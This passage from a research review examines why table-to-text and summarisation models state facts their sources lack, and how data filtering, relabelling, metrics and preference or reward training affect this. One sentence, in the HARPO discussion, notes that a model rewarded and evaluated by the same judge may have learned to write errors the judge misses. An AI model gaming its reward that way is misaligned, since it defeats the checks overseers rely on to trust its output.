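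In *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether attention to the source causes models to give the supported fact. They used RAGTruth responses in which a model had given an unfaithful value although the source contained the right one. Three models with seven or eight billion parameters continued each response from just before the error and gave the supported fact about 62% of the time. When the researchers removed what attention brought in from the source, this fell to between 8% and 14%.

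Strengthening the same contribution had the opposite effect. When the most probable next token was wrong, the models stated the supported fact 29% of the time. This rose to 58% when Chen and colleagues added the evidence's contribution at four times its normal strength, compared with 25% for a random change of the same size. Weak use of the source can therefore cause a model to write the wrong value. But this experiment needed a correct value in the source, and there is none when the source leaves the fact out.

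Researchers disagree about how often stored knowledge overrides a source. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, cites findings that models often ignore text that conflicts with what they learned. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) found that four of five models followed the supplied text at least 94% of the time when the prompt did not explicitly call up their stored knowledge. It also cites an experiment in which even an irrelevant passage made models disregard their learned answers in more than 60% of cases. Different experimental set-ups may explain much of the disagreement.

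A model that follows its source almost perfectly could still fill gaps, because the source gives it nothing to follow there. *PRISM* (2026) describes models that lacked the relevant knowledge and treated misleading cues in the text as evidence instead of detecting that information was missing. The "FBI" in Lino's caption may have had a similar effect. Competition between stored knowledge and the source is therefore a good explanation for errors in values that the source contains. When the source omits a value, the frequencies in the worked example seem to be a better explanation, since they predict an invented value even if the model uses every row of the table.

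*Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (2025) offers some indirect support for focusing on stored expectations. Its training method made models more faithful to supplied text. Training substantially changed the models' internal representations of stored knowledge but hardly changed those of the text, and the paper concludes that the gain came from suppressing stored knowledge.

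### When filling a gap is reasonable

Arguably, filling a gap is often useful inference. Filippova gives the example of a person whose table lists the position "midfielder" and the club Juventus. Calling that person a footballer is helpful. Base rates are also legitimate evidence. If a quarter of people with a certain kind of table are footballers, it is reasonable to give "footballer" a probability of 25%. But the finished sentence states the occupation as a fact, without the probability.

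An inference is reasonable only if the surrounding evidence points to the value. We could check whether the model relied on that evidence by deleting the position and the club from the table. If it still writes "footballer", it was probably relying on a general expectation, even if its answer for the original table was correct.

The value also has to be probable enough to justify the risk of an error. If a correct value scores b, a wrong one scores −c and silence scores zero, stating the value is better than silence only when its probability is above c/(b + c). With the rewards Kang and colleagues used, the threshold is 60%. If an error in a patient's record does 99 times as much harm as a correct entry does good, the threshold is 99%. The Juventus midfielder would meet both thresholds, while the footballer in the worked example would meet neither.

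The wording should be no more specific than the evidence. A position and a league may support "footballer" but not "footballer for Carlton".

Inferring something from a missing row also requires that the people who compiled the table would normally have recorded the fact. A missing death date supports writing "is" if they reliably record deaths. Lloyd's table had no birth date either, so the missing death date was weak evidence that he was alive.

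## How far do training texts that say more than their source teach the habit?

In the worked example, 90% of the writers stated an occupation that the table did not contain. Real references can also contain facts missing from their tables because of how researchers pair the two. Wikipedia editors wrote each opening sentence in WikiBio from what they knew about the person. Researchers later paired the sentences with infoboxes automatically, without requiring each infobox to contain every fact in its sentence.

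When Parikh and colleagues built ToTTo, they found how loose such pairings can be. Their program looked for Wikipedia sentences that shared a number of at least three non-zero digits with a table, matched three cells in one row, or linked to a list page whose table linked back. These rules find a sentence and a table on related subjects, but they don't check whether the table supports the rest of the sentence. Annotators found that about 30% of the sentences had no support in their tables. They deleted the unsupported parts of the others, which changed 85% of the sentences and cut their average length from 26.6 tokens to 15.9. A sentence about the sprinter Gabriele Becker lost its opening words, "After winning the German under-23 100 m title", because her table listed only international competitions.

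References that people write specially for a dataset can also diverge from their source. *Impact of Model Size on Fine-tuned LLM Performance in Data-to-Text Generation* (2024) points out that annotators interpret a table before they describe it. In its example, the reference includes the phrase "fun game", which nothing in the table supports.

Doctors usually know more about a patient than any one part of the record contains. For *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* (Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues, 2024), two medical experts compared 100 summaries that doctors had written for patients leaving hospital with the section of each patient's record that describes the hospital stay. They found 286 facts that the section contradicted or did not support. Most were probably not mistakes, since the doctors could have recorded them elsewhere in the record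 or known them without recording them. But a model that learns to produce the summary from that section alone has no access to what the doctor knew.

### How much WikiBio's references add

Dhingra and colleagues measured divergence in WikiBio by asking three crowdworkers whether each reference mentioned only information that a reader could infer from the table. By majority vote, 62% of the references contained something extra. The workers' agreement was only fair (0.30, where 1 is perfect), because they sometimes disagreed about what a reader could reasonably infer. The 62% is therefore approximate, and it is a share of sentences, not of facts.

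Other workers chose the better summary from each pair of sentences about 1,100 tables, and Dhingra and colleagues converted these choices into scores. The pointer-generator scored 0.40, the human-written references 0.20 and a template program −0.19. The workers had to count even true additions against a sentence, so the scores suggest that the network added less than the references it had learned from. Chisholm and colleagues' networks also added less than their references. The scores don't show that the pointer-generator wrote better biographies than Wikipedia's editors.

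One possible reason is that many additions are too unusual to imitate. The reference for Michael Dahlquist says that he drummed in the Seattle band Silkworm, which his infobox doesn't mention. A network trained on that text is unlikely to predict "Silkworm" for anyone else. It can much more easily learn that biographies state an occupation, and which occupations are common.

### Scores that reward the extra facts

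Developers often choose between versions of a generator by comparing their outputs with the references, so divergent references can influence a system even after training. BLEU is the most common measure. Its formula is

BLEU = B × (p_1 × p_2 × p_3 × p_4)^(1/4)

where p_n is the share of the output's n-word sequences that also occur in the reference. B is a penalty for brevity. It equals 1 if the output is at least as long as the reference, and otherwise e^(1 − r/c), where r is the length of the reference and c the length of the output.

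Dhingra and colleagues scored their three possible sentences about Dahlquist, which all start with his name and dates, with BLEU and with a measure of their own called PARENT:

| Rest of the sentence | BLEU | PARENT |
|---|---|---|
| was a drummer in the California band Grateful Dead | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| was a drummer | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| was a drummer from Seattle, Washington | 0.73 | 0.84 |

BLEU ranks the invented band first. We can see why by working through the formula. Almost every word sequence in "was a drummer" matches the reference, which gives an average of 0.95. But the sentence has 17 tokens, counting punctuation, and the reference has 22, so the brevity penalty multiplies the result by about 0.75. The Grateful Dead sentence has 23 tokens and avoids the penalty. It also gains credit for matching "in the" and "band". Leaving out the band therefore costs more than inventing one. (BLEU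 normally compares total lengths over a whole test set, so a single short sentence matters less in practice than a general tendency to write short ones.)

PARENT compares the output with the table as well as the reference. For each word sequence g, it estimates w(g), the probability that the table supports g. In the simplest version, this is the share of the words in g that appear anywhere in the table. Precision measures how much of the output is acceptable. Each sequence in the output earns

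m(g) + (1 − m(g)) × w(g)

where m(g) is the share of its occurrences that the reference matches. A sequence in the reference earns full credit, and any other sequence earns credit only to the extent that the table supports it. "Grateful" earns nothing, while "Seattle" would earn full credit even without the reference, because it is in the infobox.

Recall measures how much the output should have said but didn't. PARENT calculates it against the reference and the table separately:

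R_ref = Σ w(g) × matched(g) / Σ w(g) × count(g)

R_table = average over rows of (words of the value found in order in the output / words in the value)

The first formula adds up the sequences in the reference, weighted by the table's support for them. "Silkworm" has a weight of zero, so a generator loses nothing by leaving it out. The second formula rewards coverage. PARENT calculates recall as R_ref^(1−λ) × R_table^λ, where λ sets how much the table counts. It then combines recall with precision into one score. It calculates precision and R_ref for sequences of one to four words and takes a geometric average, as BLEU does.

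PARENT still gives credit for an unsupported word that matches the reference. Dhingra and colleagues accept this because a system is very unlikely to produce a name like "Silkworm" by chance. The assumption is less safe for common values, because a program that writes "footballer" for every missing occupation will match some references, and PARENT will count those guesses as correct.

Dhingra and colleagues also compared 13 settings of the same pointer-generator. PARENT's scores correlated with the workers' preferences at 0.76, and BLEU's at 0.41. For ROUGE, another measure of overlap with the reference, the correlation was −0.59, so a developer who relied on it would have tended to choose worse settings. Removing the divergent references from the test set did not make BLEU reliable, because the remaining references left out much of the table and BLEU gave lower scores to outputs that included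 more of it. But PARENT's scores matched the workers' preferences on only about 60% of individual pairs.

Even with newer models, output that is closer to the reference text is not consistently more faithful to the source. In Hegselmann and colleagues' study, a model trained on tens of thousands of doctors' summaries had the highest word-overlap scores, but medical experts rated GPT-4's summaries much better, including on unsupported content. *A Diagnostic Study of Faithfulness in Diffusion Language Models for Table-to-Text Generation* found a similar mismatch between similarity and faithfulness on ToTTo.

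### Changing the training data

Reference texts that say more than their source and outputs that invent facts often occur together, but sparse tables could cause both. To show that the references cause the inventions, researchers have to change the training data and keep the test the same.

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Faithfulness in Open Domain Table-to-text Generation from an Entity-centric View*, ran several experiments of this kind on WikiPerson, a dataset of biographies that average more than four sentences. They started with the table for Tom J. Murray, a Tennessee politician, which gave no burial place. BART, a language model trained first on a large body of general text and then on WikiPerson, wrote that he was buried in Jackson's Oakwood Cemetery, but he was buried in the city's Hollywood Cemetery. Liu and colleagues concluded that the invention came from the WikiPerson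 references and not from BART's earlier knowledge. The example alone is weak evidence for this, because a model can also misremember what it learned from general text.

Their experiments are more convincing. They used software to find names, places, dates and similar items in each text, and counted those that matched nothing in the table. The training references had 9.6 unmatched items per 100 tokens. These are the results for BART under different kinds of training:

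| Training data | Unmatched items per 100 tokens | Table facts covered | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full dataset | 9.9 | 98% | 82 |
| First sentence of each reference | 4.3 | 75% | 26 |
| Random 5% of the pairs | 9.4 | 98% | 62 |
| The 5% with the fewest unmatched items | 1.8 | 99% | 47 |
| Full dataset with outlines | 6.9 | 99% | 46 |
| Full dataset with outlines and the missing items added to the source | 1.5 | 99% | 36 |

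Keeping only first sentences reduced inventions, but it also removed the parts of a biography where a burial place would appear. The model may simply have learned to stop earlier. Choosing the cleanest 5% avoids most of this problem, since the model still covered nearly all of the table. But people whose biographies contain few unmatched items may differ from others, for example by having fuller tables. (BLEU fell from 26.8 with the random pairs to 11.8 with the clean ones, so it would have favoured the model that invented about five times as often.)

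The last two rows are the best test. Both models learned from the same references and received an outline showing the order of the facts. For one model, Liu and colleagues also expanded the training sources to include every item that appeared in the reference but not in the table. The references still mentioned burial places, but now the sources did too. When both models were later given only ordinary tables, the rate of unmatched items was 1.5 for the model trained on expanded sources and 6.9 for the other. Since the references were the same, their wording can't explain the difference.

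The software counts only certain kinds of item, so it would miss an invented adjective. Liu and colleagues therefore had readers mark every invented word in outputs from versions of the models that planned an outline before writing. These readers marked 15.3% of the words from the model trained on the original sources and 8.1% from the model trained on the fuller sources, a smaller reduction than the software measured.

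Another of their experiments shows that unsupported content isn't the only influence. They used one-sentence references and deleted the table rows that each sentence did not mention. The references did not change, and their rate of unmatched items stayed at 6.0. Yet BART's rate rose from 4.3 to 6.3, and its sentences grew from about 26 tokens to 35. It had learned from pairs in which the sentence used everything in the table, so it put more into each sentence. Liu and colleagues suggest that removing information from the source also makes a model behave more like a general text generator.

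### Additions and omissions

Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser (2019), in *Semantic Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language Generation*, also changed the sources and kept the texts. They used E2E, a dataset of restaurant descriptions in which crowdworkers often left out facts from the record or added others, and corrected each record with a script to match its description. TGen, a neural generator with a component that checks outputs for missing and extra slots, made errors on 4.27% of slots after training on the original data and 0.12% after training on the corrected data. That is a 97% reduction, but almost all of the original errors were omissions.

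To find out whether additions in the training data cause additions in the output, we need the results of a further test in which they corrected only one kind of error at a time. These are TGen's average error counts on a corrected test set with 11,547 slots:

| Training data | Slots added | Slots left out |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 45.6 | 415.4 |
| Only omissions corrected | 42.8 | 162.0 |
| Only additions corrected | 6.0 | 373.6 |
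| Both corrected | 7.8 | 83.0 |

Correcting the additions in the training texts removed 87% of the additions in TGen's output, while correcting the omissions barely affected them. Dušek and colleagues emphasise omissions, which were far more common, and say that correcting them reduced both kinds of error. But correcting omissions reduced additions mainly on the original test set, where TGen had added only about six slots before the correction.

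A restaurant record can have up to eight slots, and the 1,847 test records left about 3,200 slots empty. By a rough estimate from the same figures, TGen filled about 1.4% of these empty slots after training on the original data, and about 0.2% after training with the additions corrected. Both rates are low, perhaps because a restaurant description can easily leave out the price range. The same amount of divergence may lead to more invented facts in a genre where facts are harder to omit, such as biography.

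Correcting the data did not help every system. SC-LSTM, an older type of neural generator, made errors on 31.5% of slots before the correction and 29.4% after it, and its additions rose slightly. Dušek and colleagues suspect SC-LSTM relied too heavily on replacing values with placeholders, which worked badly on this dataset.

### Language models and instruction data

Fine-tuning on a small set of references can change how often a large language model invents facts, even though the model has already learned from far more text. Hegselmann and colleagues fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on the doctors' 100 original summaries, and separately on the same summaries after removing or replacing the unsupported facts. On 20 new patients, the model trained on the originals averaged 2.60 unsupported facts per summary, close to the doctors' 2.86. The model trained on the cleaned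 summaries averaged 1.55 and left out about as many key facts as the first model. In one case, the first model's summary included an instruction to increase a diabetes drug to 1,000 mg twice a day, a dose that was not in the patient's record. The second model's summary instead included an instruction to keep taking medications as before.

The results varied widely between patients, so 20 summaries are too few to measure the effect precisely. GPT-4 saw five example summaries in its prompt instead of being fine-tuned. It averaged 0.70 unsupported facts per summary with the original examples and 0.40 with cleaned ones, a difference of six facts across the 20 summaries.

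*Instruction Tuning with and without Context* (2025) supports the same conclusion. It compared training on instructions and answers alone with training that added a relevant supporting text. Adding the text made models rely more on supplied material later. As in Liu and colleagues' experiment, the answers were the same and only the information available to the model differed. However, the models trained with the text also had practice in using it, which could account for some of the gain.

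*TrueBrief* (2026) studied summarisation with preference tuning, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse responses. Faithfulness fell when the researchers put much more unsupported content into the responses labelled as better. This is unsurprising, since the training explicitly favoured unfaithful text, but it shows that models can learn the habit from preference tuning as well as from imitating references.

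Many instruction datasets have no source, so the model has to answer from memory. A training answer then diverges if it contains facts the model doesn't know, which *Aligning Large Language Models to Follow Instructions and Hallucinate Less* (2025) also identifies as a cause of invention. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) varied the share of known facts in the training answers while keeping the prompts the same. When all the facts were known, evidence supported 52% of the claims in the model's biographies, compared with 39% when half or none were known. They also cite a 2025 study by Thulke and colleagues that is closer to the case of a table, which found that removing unfaithful answers from the training data made models more faithful to retrieved documents.

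### Inventions that remain after cleaning

Divergent references are not the whole explanation, because models trained on cleaned references still invent facts. Annotators for the ToTTo dataset removed phrases that the source didn't support. Parikh and colleagues then had people judge 500 outputs from each of their two best models. The judges rated 76.2% and 73.6% of the outputs faithful, compared with 93.6% of the references.

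Both models used BERT, a language model already trained on general text. For one model, that text included Wikipedia, and therefore the original sentences with their unsupported phrases. The other model's BERT was trained only on books, and that model scored 76.2%, so memorized sentences can't explain most of the errors. Both models could still have learned from general text what sentences of this kind usually contain.

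ToTTo is weaker evidence about models filling gaps in their source than about faithfulness in general, because an unfaithful output can also misstate something the source contains. For example, one model wrote that the 1956 motorcycle season had eight grand prix races, when the table showed six. Parikh and colleagues don't report how many of the unfaithful outputs filled a gap.

The source also fully supports the ToTTo references only if the model receives the page title as well as the table. In a sample of 100 ToTTo sentences, 82 needed the title, often because it named the person. One reference states that Michael Pillarella played Tommy in the 2012 film *Pizza Bagel*. A model that received the highlighted cells and the title named Pillarella, but a version that did not receive the title gave the part to "Harris". Without the title, the reference once again contained a fact missing from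 the source. The same thing may have happened with *Kids in Love*, where the reference named an actress who was missing from the table.

Larger models trained on ToTTo could still be more faithful to their source. *SCOPE* (2025) presents a training method designed to make outputs more faithful. It reports that annotators compared 125 pairs of Llama 2 outputs and found the new method more faithful than ordinary fine-tuning in 40% of pairs and less faithful in 15%. The annotators had to prefer a sentence that stuck to the table over one that added correct information.

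Models can also invent facts more often than their training data does. In *Wizard of Wikipedia*, a dataset of conversations, one speaker has a short passage of facts to draw on. *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models* (Dziri, Milton and colleagues, 2022) found that 62% of the human responses examined contained something the passage did not support. After training on this dataset, GPT-2 produced such content in 81% of its responses. CTRL, a version given signals to steer it towards supported statements, did so in 36%, though it often copied the passage without responding to the conversation.

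Dziri and colleagues conclude that both the data and the models contribute to unsupported responses. They suggest several causes, including the decoding method, but did not test them separately. Their decoding method sampled each word from the most probable candidates, which together made up 60% of the probability. This could make the model do nearly all the time what most writers do, as greedy decoding did in the worked example. But over half of the unsupported human responses contained opinions or personal experiences, so the increase doesn't measure how often GPT-2 filled a factual gap.

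Mahapatra and Garain grouped test examples by how far the reference diverged from the source, and found that T5, OPT and Llama 2 models were less consistent with the source where divergence was higher. This correlation doesn't show whether divergent training data taught the models to make errors, because a model doesn't see the test reference when it writes. A highly divergent reference may simply indicate a sparse table, which gives any model more gaps to fill.

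In Hegselmann and colleagues' study, cleaned summaries did not stop Llama 2 from inventing facts either. Without example summaries, GPT-4 averaged 0.45 unsupported facts per summary, slightly more than with cleaned examples and less than with the originals. These nine additions were mostly small. The experts labelled eight as unsupported words and one as a medical condition that the record did not mention.

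## What do filtering, correcting and labelling the training data achieve?

When many reference texts contain facts that their source tables lack, developers can remove the worst pairs, edit them, or keep every pair and label the unreliable ones. Any of these methods can make the generator invent less but also leave out more of the table's facts, because a reference with an unsupported phrase usually also shows how to express facts that are in the table.

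### Removing noisy examples

Filippova scored every WikiBio pair by the share of words in the reference that did not appear in the table, then trained a network on only the cleanest 20%, about 117,000 pairs. Precision on PARENT, the measure that uses both the table and the reference, was barely higher than for the same network trained on every pair (76.3 against 75.9), and recall was about a tenth lower (37.7 against 42.0).

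Filtering worked much better with BART on WikiPerson than with Filippova's network, greatly reducing invention without reducing coverage. BART had already learned to write from general text, while Filippova's network had to learn English from the pairs left after filtering. PARENT may also understate the gain, since it gives credit for unsupported words that match the reference, and nobody rated the filtered network's sentences by hand.

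When a reference has several sentences, researchers can delete only those with unsupported facts. Flores and Cohan (2024), in *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation*, looked for names, dates, numbers and medical conditions that were missing from the source text, and deleted either the sentence containing the item or the whole example. On news summaries from CNN and the Daily Mail, 68% of outputs contained an unsupported item after ordinary training, 67% after deleting examples and 32% after deleting sentences.

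The medical summaries, from the Cochrane reviews, show a clear case of genre pressure. Some references state that "the evidence is current to" a certain date, which the source does not give, and models learned to write the phrase with wrong dates. Deleting every example with an unsupported item left only 245 of 3,568 examples. After training on those, 37% of outputs still had an unsupported item, compared with 69% after ordinary training. The BBC summaries in XSum are more like WikiBio, because each is a single sentence and deleting it removes the whole example. Removing nearly half of the XSum data lowered the share of outputs with an unsupported item only from 77% to about 70%.

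### Why loss truncation suits WikiBio badly

Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, used the model's own loss to decide which training examples to drop. They trained the model on all the examples, then continued training but skipped any example whose loss was above a cutoff, which they updated from the latest 10,000 examples. They had checked 300 news headlines by hand and found that 35% contained a fact missing from the article, such as "Thursday" in a headline about Microsoft. These headlines had an average loss of 34.3, compared with 20.5 for the others.

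When truncation dropped 60% of examples, crowdworkers rated the model's headlines 3.79 on average for factual accuracy, compared with 3.51 for ordinary training with beam search and 3.63 for the human headlines. But the truncated model also used an extra step, which generated many headlines and picked one from the most probable tenth. Kang and Hashimoto did not report accuracy ratings for ordinary training with that step, so truncation may account for only part of the gain.

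The method assumes that unsupported text is hard to predict, but the opposite is often true in the earlier example of 1,000 people. The combined loss for "a footballer" after "was" is −ln 0.25, or 1.39. It is 1.90 for "a politician", 2.30 for "born", and higher for each of the rare jobs. If the sentences are otherwise equally predictable, dropping the 60% with the highest loss removes all 500 people with rare jobs and all 100 references that leave the occupation out, so only footballers and politicians remain. The model would then write "footballer" with a probability of 63% and would have no examples that leave the occupation out.

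Real sentences differ in many other ways, so the sorting would be less neat. Neither of these studies tested WikiBio, but Flores and Cohan found a similar problem in XSum. After one pass through the data, examples with unsupported items had an average loss of 0.049, against 0.043 for the rest, and the two groups overlapped heavily. Within the noisy examples, the unsupported names and dates were easier to predict than the supported ones. Loss truncation lowered the share of XSum outputs with an unsupported item only from 77% to 73%. In WikiBio, 62% of the references contain something the source leaves out, so even a perfect cutoff would discard most of the data.

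### Correcting the references

*Revisiting Challenges in Data-to-Text Generation with Fact Grounding* (Wang, 2020) edited RotoWire, a dataset that pairs basketball reports with game statistics. About 40% of the content in the reports had no match in the statistics. In a sample of 30 reports, 44% of the unsupported statements were about a player's or team's history, such as a recent injury or a career high, and 21% were about the schedule. The rest described moments in the game, combined several players' figures or drew a conclusion, such as that one player had carried the team.

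Wang wrote rules to match each number in a report to a player or team and a type of statistic. Wang then kept a run of sentences about the same player or team only if at least one of its numbers had a match. This cut the average report from 334 words to 206. Wang also added statistics to the tables, such as points by quarter, but this raised the share of numbers with a match only from 72% to 74%, because most of the missing information was too varied to restore.

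To measure the effect of the cuts, Wang trained three existing systems on the original and the shortened reports and tested them on the original test set:

| System | Training reports | Stated figures that match the table | Figures per report | Share of the human writer's figures included | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic network with copying | Original | 74.8% | 23.7 | 36.2% | 14.2 |
| | Shortened | 79.9% | 23.4 | 33.4% | 8.7 |
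| Network that first plans which facts to use | Original | 87.5% | 34.3 | 51.2% | 16.5 |
| | Shortened | 91.5% | 33.5 | 49.1% | 10.3 |
| Network that tracks each player and team | Original | 91.9% | 21.5 | 38.3% | 16.1 |
| | Shortened | 93.1% | 30.7 | 41.7% | 10.2 |

All three generators became more accurate, and coverage fell slightly for two of them. The third wrote repetitive reports, nearly all of which opened with the score and then called one team "the superior shooters". BLEU scores fell mainly because the metric penalises short outputs.

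These figures are a poor measure of how often the systems invent facts that the table leaves out. The accuracy measure only counts a number if the rules can match it to a type of statistic in the table, so an invented knee injury would not affect the score. The gain shows that the systems copied available numbers more reliably. Wang suggests that the unsupported material had interfered with learning when and where to copy. Wang also read reports on 30 games by the planning network, trained and tested on the new dataset, and found that about 3% of sentences had no support. There is no comparable count for the original data, so we can't tell how far this share fell.

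### Labelling whole examples

Filippova's method keeps all of the data. Each training table starts with a tag for one of five noise levels, and each level covers a fifth of the pairs. The network learns what references at each level are like. When it describes a new person, it always receives the tag for the cleanest level.

Filippova tested two ways of scoring the noise. The first uses word overlap:

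noise = 1 − (distinct words in the reference that are also in the table) / (distinct words in the reference)

The second method compares two networks trained on the same references. One receives the table, and the other receives only the sentence so far. A word counts as noise if the network with the table failed to predict it and gave it a lower probability than the network without the table. The score is the number of noise words divided by the length of the reference.

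Suppose a reference reads "[first name] [last name] is a french writer" and the table gives the occupation but not the nationality. After "is a", the network with the table puts most of its probability on "writer" and very little on "french". The network without the table isn't given the occupation, so it spreads its probability over many words, including nationalities, and gives "french" a higher probability. The word therefore counts as noise, and one noisy word out of six gives a score of 0.17. Word overlap gives 0.5 because it also counts "is" and "a" as noise, since they aren't in the table.

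The second method is better at recognising paraphrases and inferences, but its formula never counts a word as unsupported if the network given the table predicted it correctly. If that network has learned to write "footballer" whenever the table omits the occupation, the formula does not count that word in any reference that adds it. The score is therefore least sensitive to the most common additions, because they are the easiest for a network to learn.

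Three people rated each network's sentences about 200 tables:

| Network | Fluent | Faithful | Faithful or mostly faithful | Table cells expressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tag | 90% | 51% | 67% | 4.5 |
| Tag from word overlap | 93% | 76% | 82% | 4.3 |
| Tag from the two networks | 96% | 66% | 80% | 4.5 |

Faithfulness rose by 25 points with a loss of 0.2 cells in coverage, or by 15 points with no loss. Tian and colleagues' cautious system covered only 4.1 cells in the same test.

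The tag also did better than the filter when both used word overlap. The cleanest level contains the same fifth of the data that Filippova kept when filtering, but the tag reached a PARENT precision of 79.5 and a recall of 40.9, compared with 76.3 and 37.7 for the filter. The network evidently still learned something useful about writing biographies from the noisy pairs.

### Labelling individual words

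Giving a whole sentence one label is imprecise when the source table supports only part of it. For example, the reference text for Kian Emadi describes him as a British track cyclist born on 29 July 1992, but his table doesn't support the birth date or nationality, only the cycling. Rebuffel, Roberti and colleagues (2021) therefore labelled each word separately in *Controlling Hallucinations at Word Level in Data-to-Text Generation*.

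Their program gives a noun, adjective or number a score of 1 if it appears in the table. Otherwise, the word can get a partial score if it often appears alongside one of the table's entries elsewhere in the dataset. The program averages the scores within each phrase that expresses a single idea, and labels the phrase unsupported if the average is 0.4 or less. Measured against human labels, the program found 60% of the unsupported words, and 81% of the words it flagged were unsupported.

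Their generator has three decoders, the parts of a network that produce words. One is meant to handle content, one unsupported material and one fluency. The generator takes a weighted combination of their internal states before it chooses each word. During training, the weights for a supported word are 0.5 for content and 0.5 for fluency. For an unsupported word, the content decoder's weight goes to the decoder for unsupported material instead. To generate new sentences, the researchers set the weights to 0.4 for content, 0.1 for unsupported material and 0.5 for fluency. Reducing the 0.1 to zero made the sentences slightly more precise but lowered their recall.

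They also tried deleting the flagged words from the references and training a standard network on what was left. These are the results on WikiBio, with human ratings based on 300 tables:

| Source of the sentences | Words labelled unsupported | Average words | Rated fully factual | Table cells expressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| References | 23.8% | 19.2 | 32% | 4.47 |
| Standard network | 4.2% | 13.8 | not rated | not rated |
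| Standard network, flagged words deleted | 0.7% | 12.0 | 86% | 4.07 |
| Three decoders | 1.4% | 14.6 | 77% | 4.46 |

Deleting words from the training references produced the most factual sentences, but those sentences left out more of the table. Wayne Dynes's table lists his birth date and his occupations of professor, historian and encyclopedist. The network trained on the shortened references wrote only that he "is a professor". The three-decoder version included his birth date and more of his occupations, but it also called him American, which is not in the table.

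The first column of results uses the same automatic labels that guided the training, so it probably overstates how well both remedies work. The human ratings are more trustworthy, but they don't include the standard network. Rebuffel and colleagues had people rate that network in a second test, where they trained on ToTTo's original references, before annotators corrected them. In this test, 21% of the standard network's sentences were fully factual, compared with 32% with Filippova's word-overlap tag, 50% with words deleted from the references and 56% with three decoders. Only 9% of the sentences from the network trained on references with deleted words were fully fluent. All of these percentages are multiples of 1/34, after rounding, which suggests a very small sample.

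### Does shorter output explain the gains?

A shorter sentence can hold fewer invented facts, so a remedy might reduce errors just by making the model stop earlier. Length can matter even when researchers measure errors per word. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025) found that the last parts of model-written summaries tend to be the least faithful, especially in longer summaries, so cutting them off would lower the average number of errors per word.

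Shorter answers can account for an entire apparent gain in faithfulness. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) compared concise and verbose answers to questions about supplied documents, with 50 answers of each kind. The concise answers scored higher for faithfulness, but the verbose ones scored higher once the scores were adjusted for length. A length limit doesn't always reduce unfaithful content, either. In *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026), a limit reduced unfaithful content in summaries from 9.0% to 5.6% for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but the rate for Jais-70B rose from 15.7% to 18.2%.

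The three-decoder network's sentences were longer than the standard network's, yet by the automatic labels they contained about 0.21 unsupported words each, against 0.58, so length is a poor explanation for the difference. Wang's planning network, by contrast, wrote much shorter reports after training on the shortened ones. Its BLEU brevity penalty implies that they fell from about 96% to 61% of the length of the human reports. But the number of figures per report fell by only 2%, so most of the lost text was not statistics.

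The evidence on Filippova's tags is weaker because the average sentence length for the network without a tag isn't known. Sentences averaged 17.8 tokens with the word-overlap tag, 18.7 with the two-network tag and 17.2 with Tian and colleagues' system. Of the three, the word-overlap tag had the highest share of sentences rated fully faithful, although Tian and colleagues' system wrote shorter ones. Still, Filippova suspects that the word-overlap tag may partly mark the shortest references. The two-network tag left coverage of the table unchanged, which is better evidence that the gain didn't come from saying less.

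### Preference training and rewards

Recent methods for large language models rely less on sorting the training data and more on comparing or scoring possible outputs. *SCOPE* (2025) creates a bad version of each reference for the model to avoid. It first fine-tunes a model on half of the dataset. That model then writes a sentence for each table in the other half, but at each step the next token has a 40% to 60% chance of coming from the original language model, which does not receive the table. The result is usually fluent but contains claims the table doesn't support.

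The second stage is preference tuning. For a source c, a reference y and a corrupted sentence y⁻, training minimises

−ln σ(β × [ln(p(y|c) / p_0(y|c)) − ln(p(y⁻|c) / p_0(y⁻|c))])

where p is the model in training, p_0 is the model after the first stage, β is a constant, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model raises the probability of the reference relative to the corrupted sentence. Ordinary training never shows the model which additions to avoid.

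With the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 on ToTTo, GPT-4 judged the output more faithful than that of ordinary fine-tuning in 35% of comparisons and less faithful in 18%, similar to the human judgements. The share of the table's wording that appeared in the output also rose, from 80.6% to 86.1%, so the model didn't become more faithful by leaving out the table's contents. The output did become somewhat less similar to the references, with BLEU on the restaurant dataset E2E falling from 41.8 to 38.7.

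This method treats the reference as the good example, which is reasonable for ToTTo's corrected references. On WikiBio, it would often teach the model to prefer text with unsupported facts. Results on XSum suggest it can still help with noisy references, perhaps because the corrupted versions are even worse. An automatic faithfulness score on XSum rose from 56 to 65, while overlap with the references fell sharply.

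Reinforcement learning doesn't need a faithful reference for every source, but it needs a reliable way to score outputs. In *HARPO*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to find unsupported passages and used it as a judge. A response scores 1 if the judge finds none. Otherwise it loses points in proportion to the length of the unsupported text, so a response that is one-fifth unsupported scores −0.2. The judge also rates the quality of the writing, including its completeness, but this rating only counts if the judge found no unsupported passages. Better style therefore can't offset an invented fact, and the completeness rating discourages the model from writing almost nothing.

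For the four-billion-parameter Qwen3, the share of answers with unsupported content fell from 3.29% to 1.02% on questions about several documents, and the model's creative-writing score rose from 17% to 28%. However, the same judge provided the training rewards and the final error rates, so the model may partly have learned to write errors that the judge misses. In a separate test on descriptions of structured data, the judge missed 23% of the responses that people had marked as containing errors.

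Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness*, avoided the need for a trained judge by using questions with known answers. They took facts from Wikidata, had GPT-4o write a passage and a question around them, and sometimes replaced the true answer with a false one so that the model had to follow the passage. When they rewarded only correct short answers, the models tended to copy pieces of the passage and lost the ability to write longer responses. They then also asked for a long answer, and rewarded it if the model could work out the correct short answer from the long one alone. This raised the overall score of an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model by 22.6% across 11 tasks. But every training question had an answer in its passage, so the model could learn to prefer the passage to its memory but never practised what to do when the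 passage leaves a fact out.

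## Does copying from the source prevent invention?

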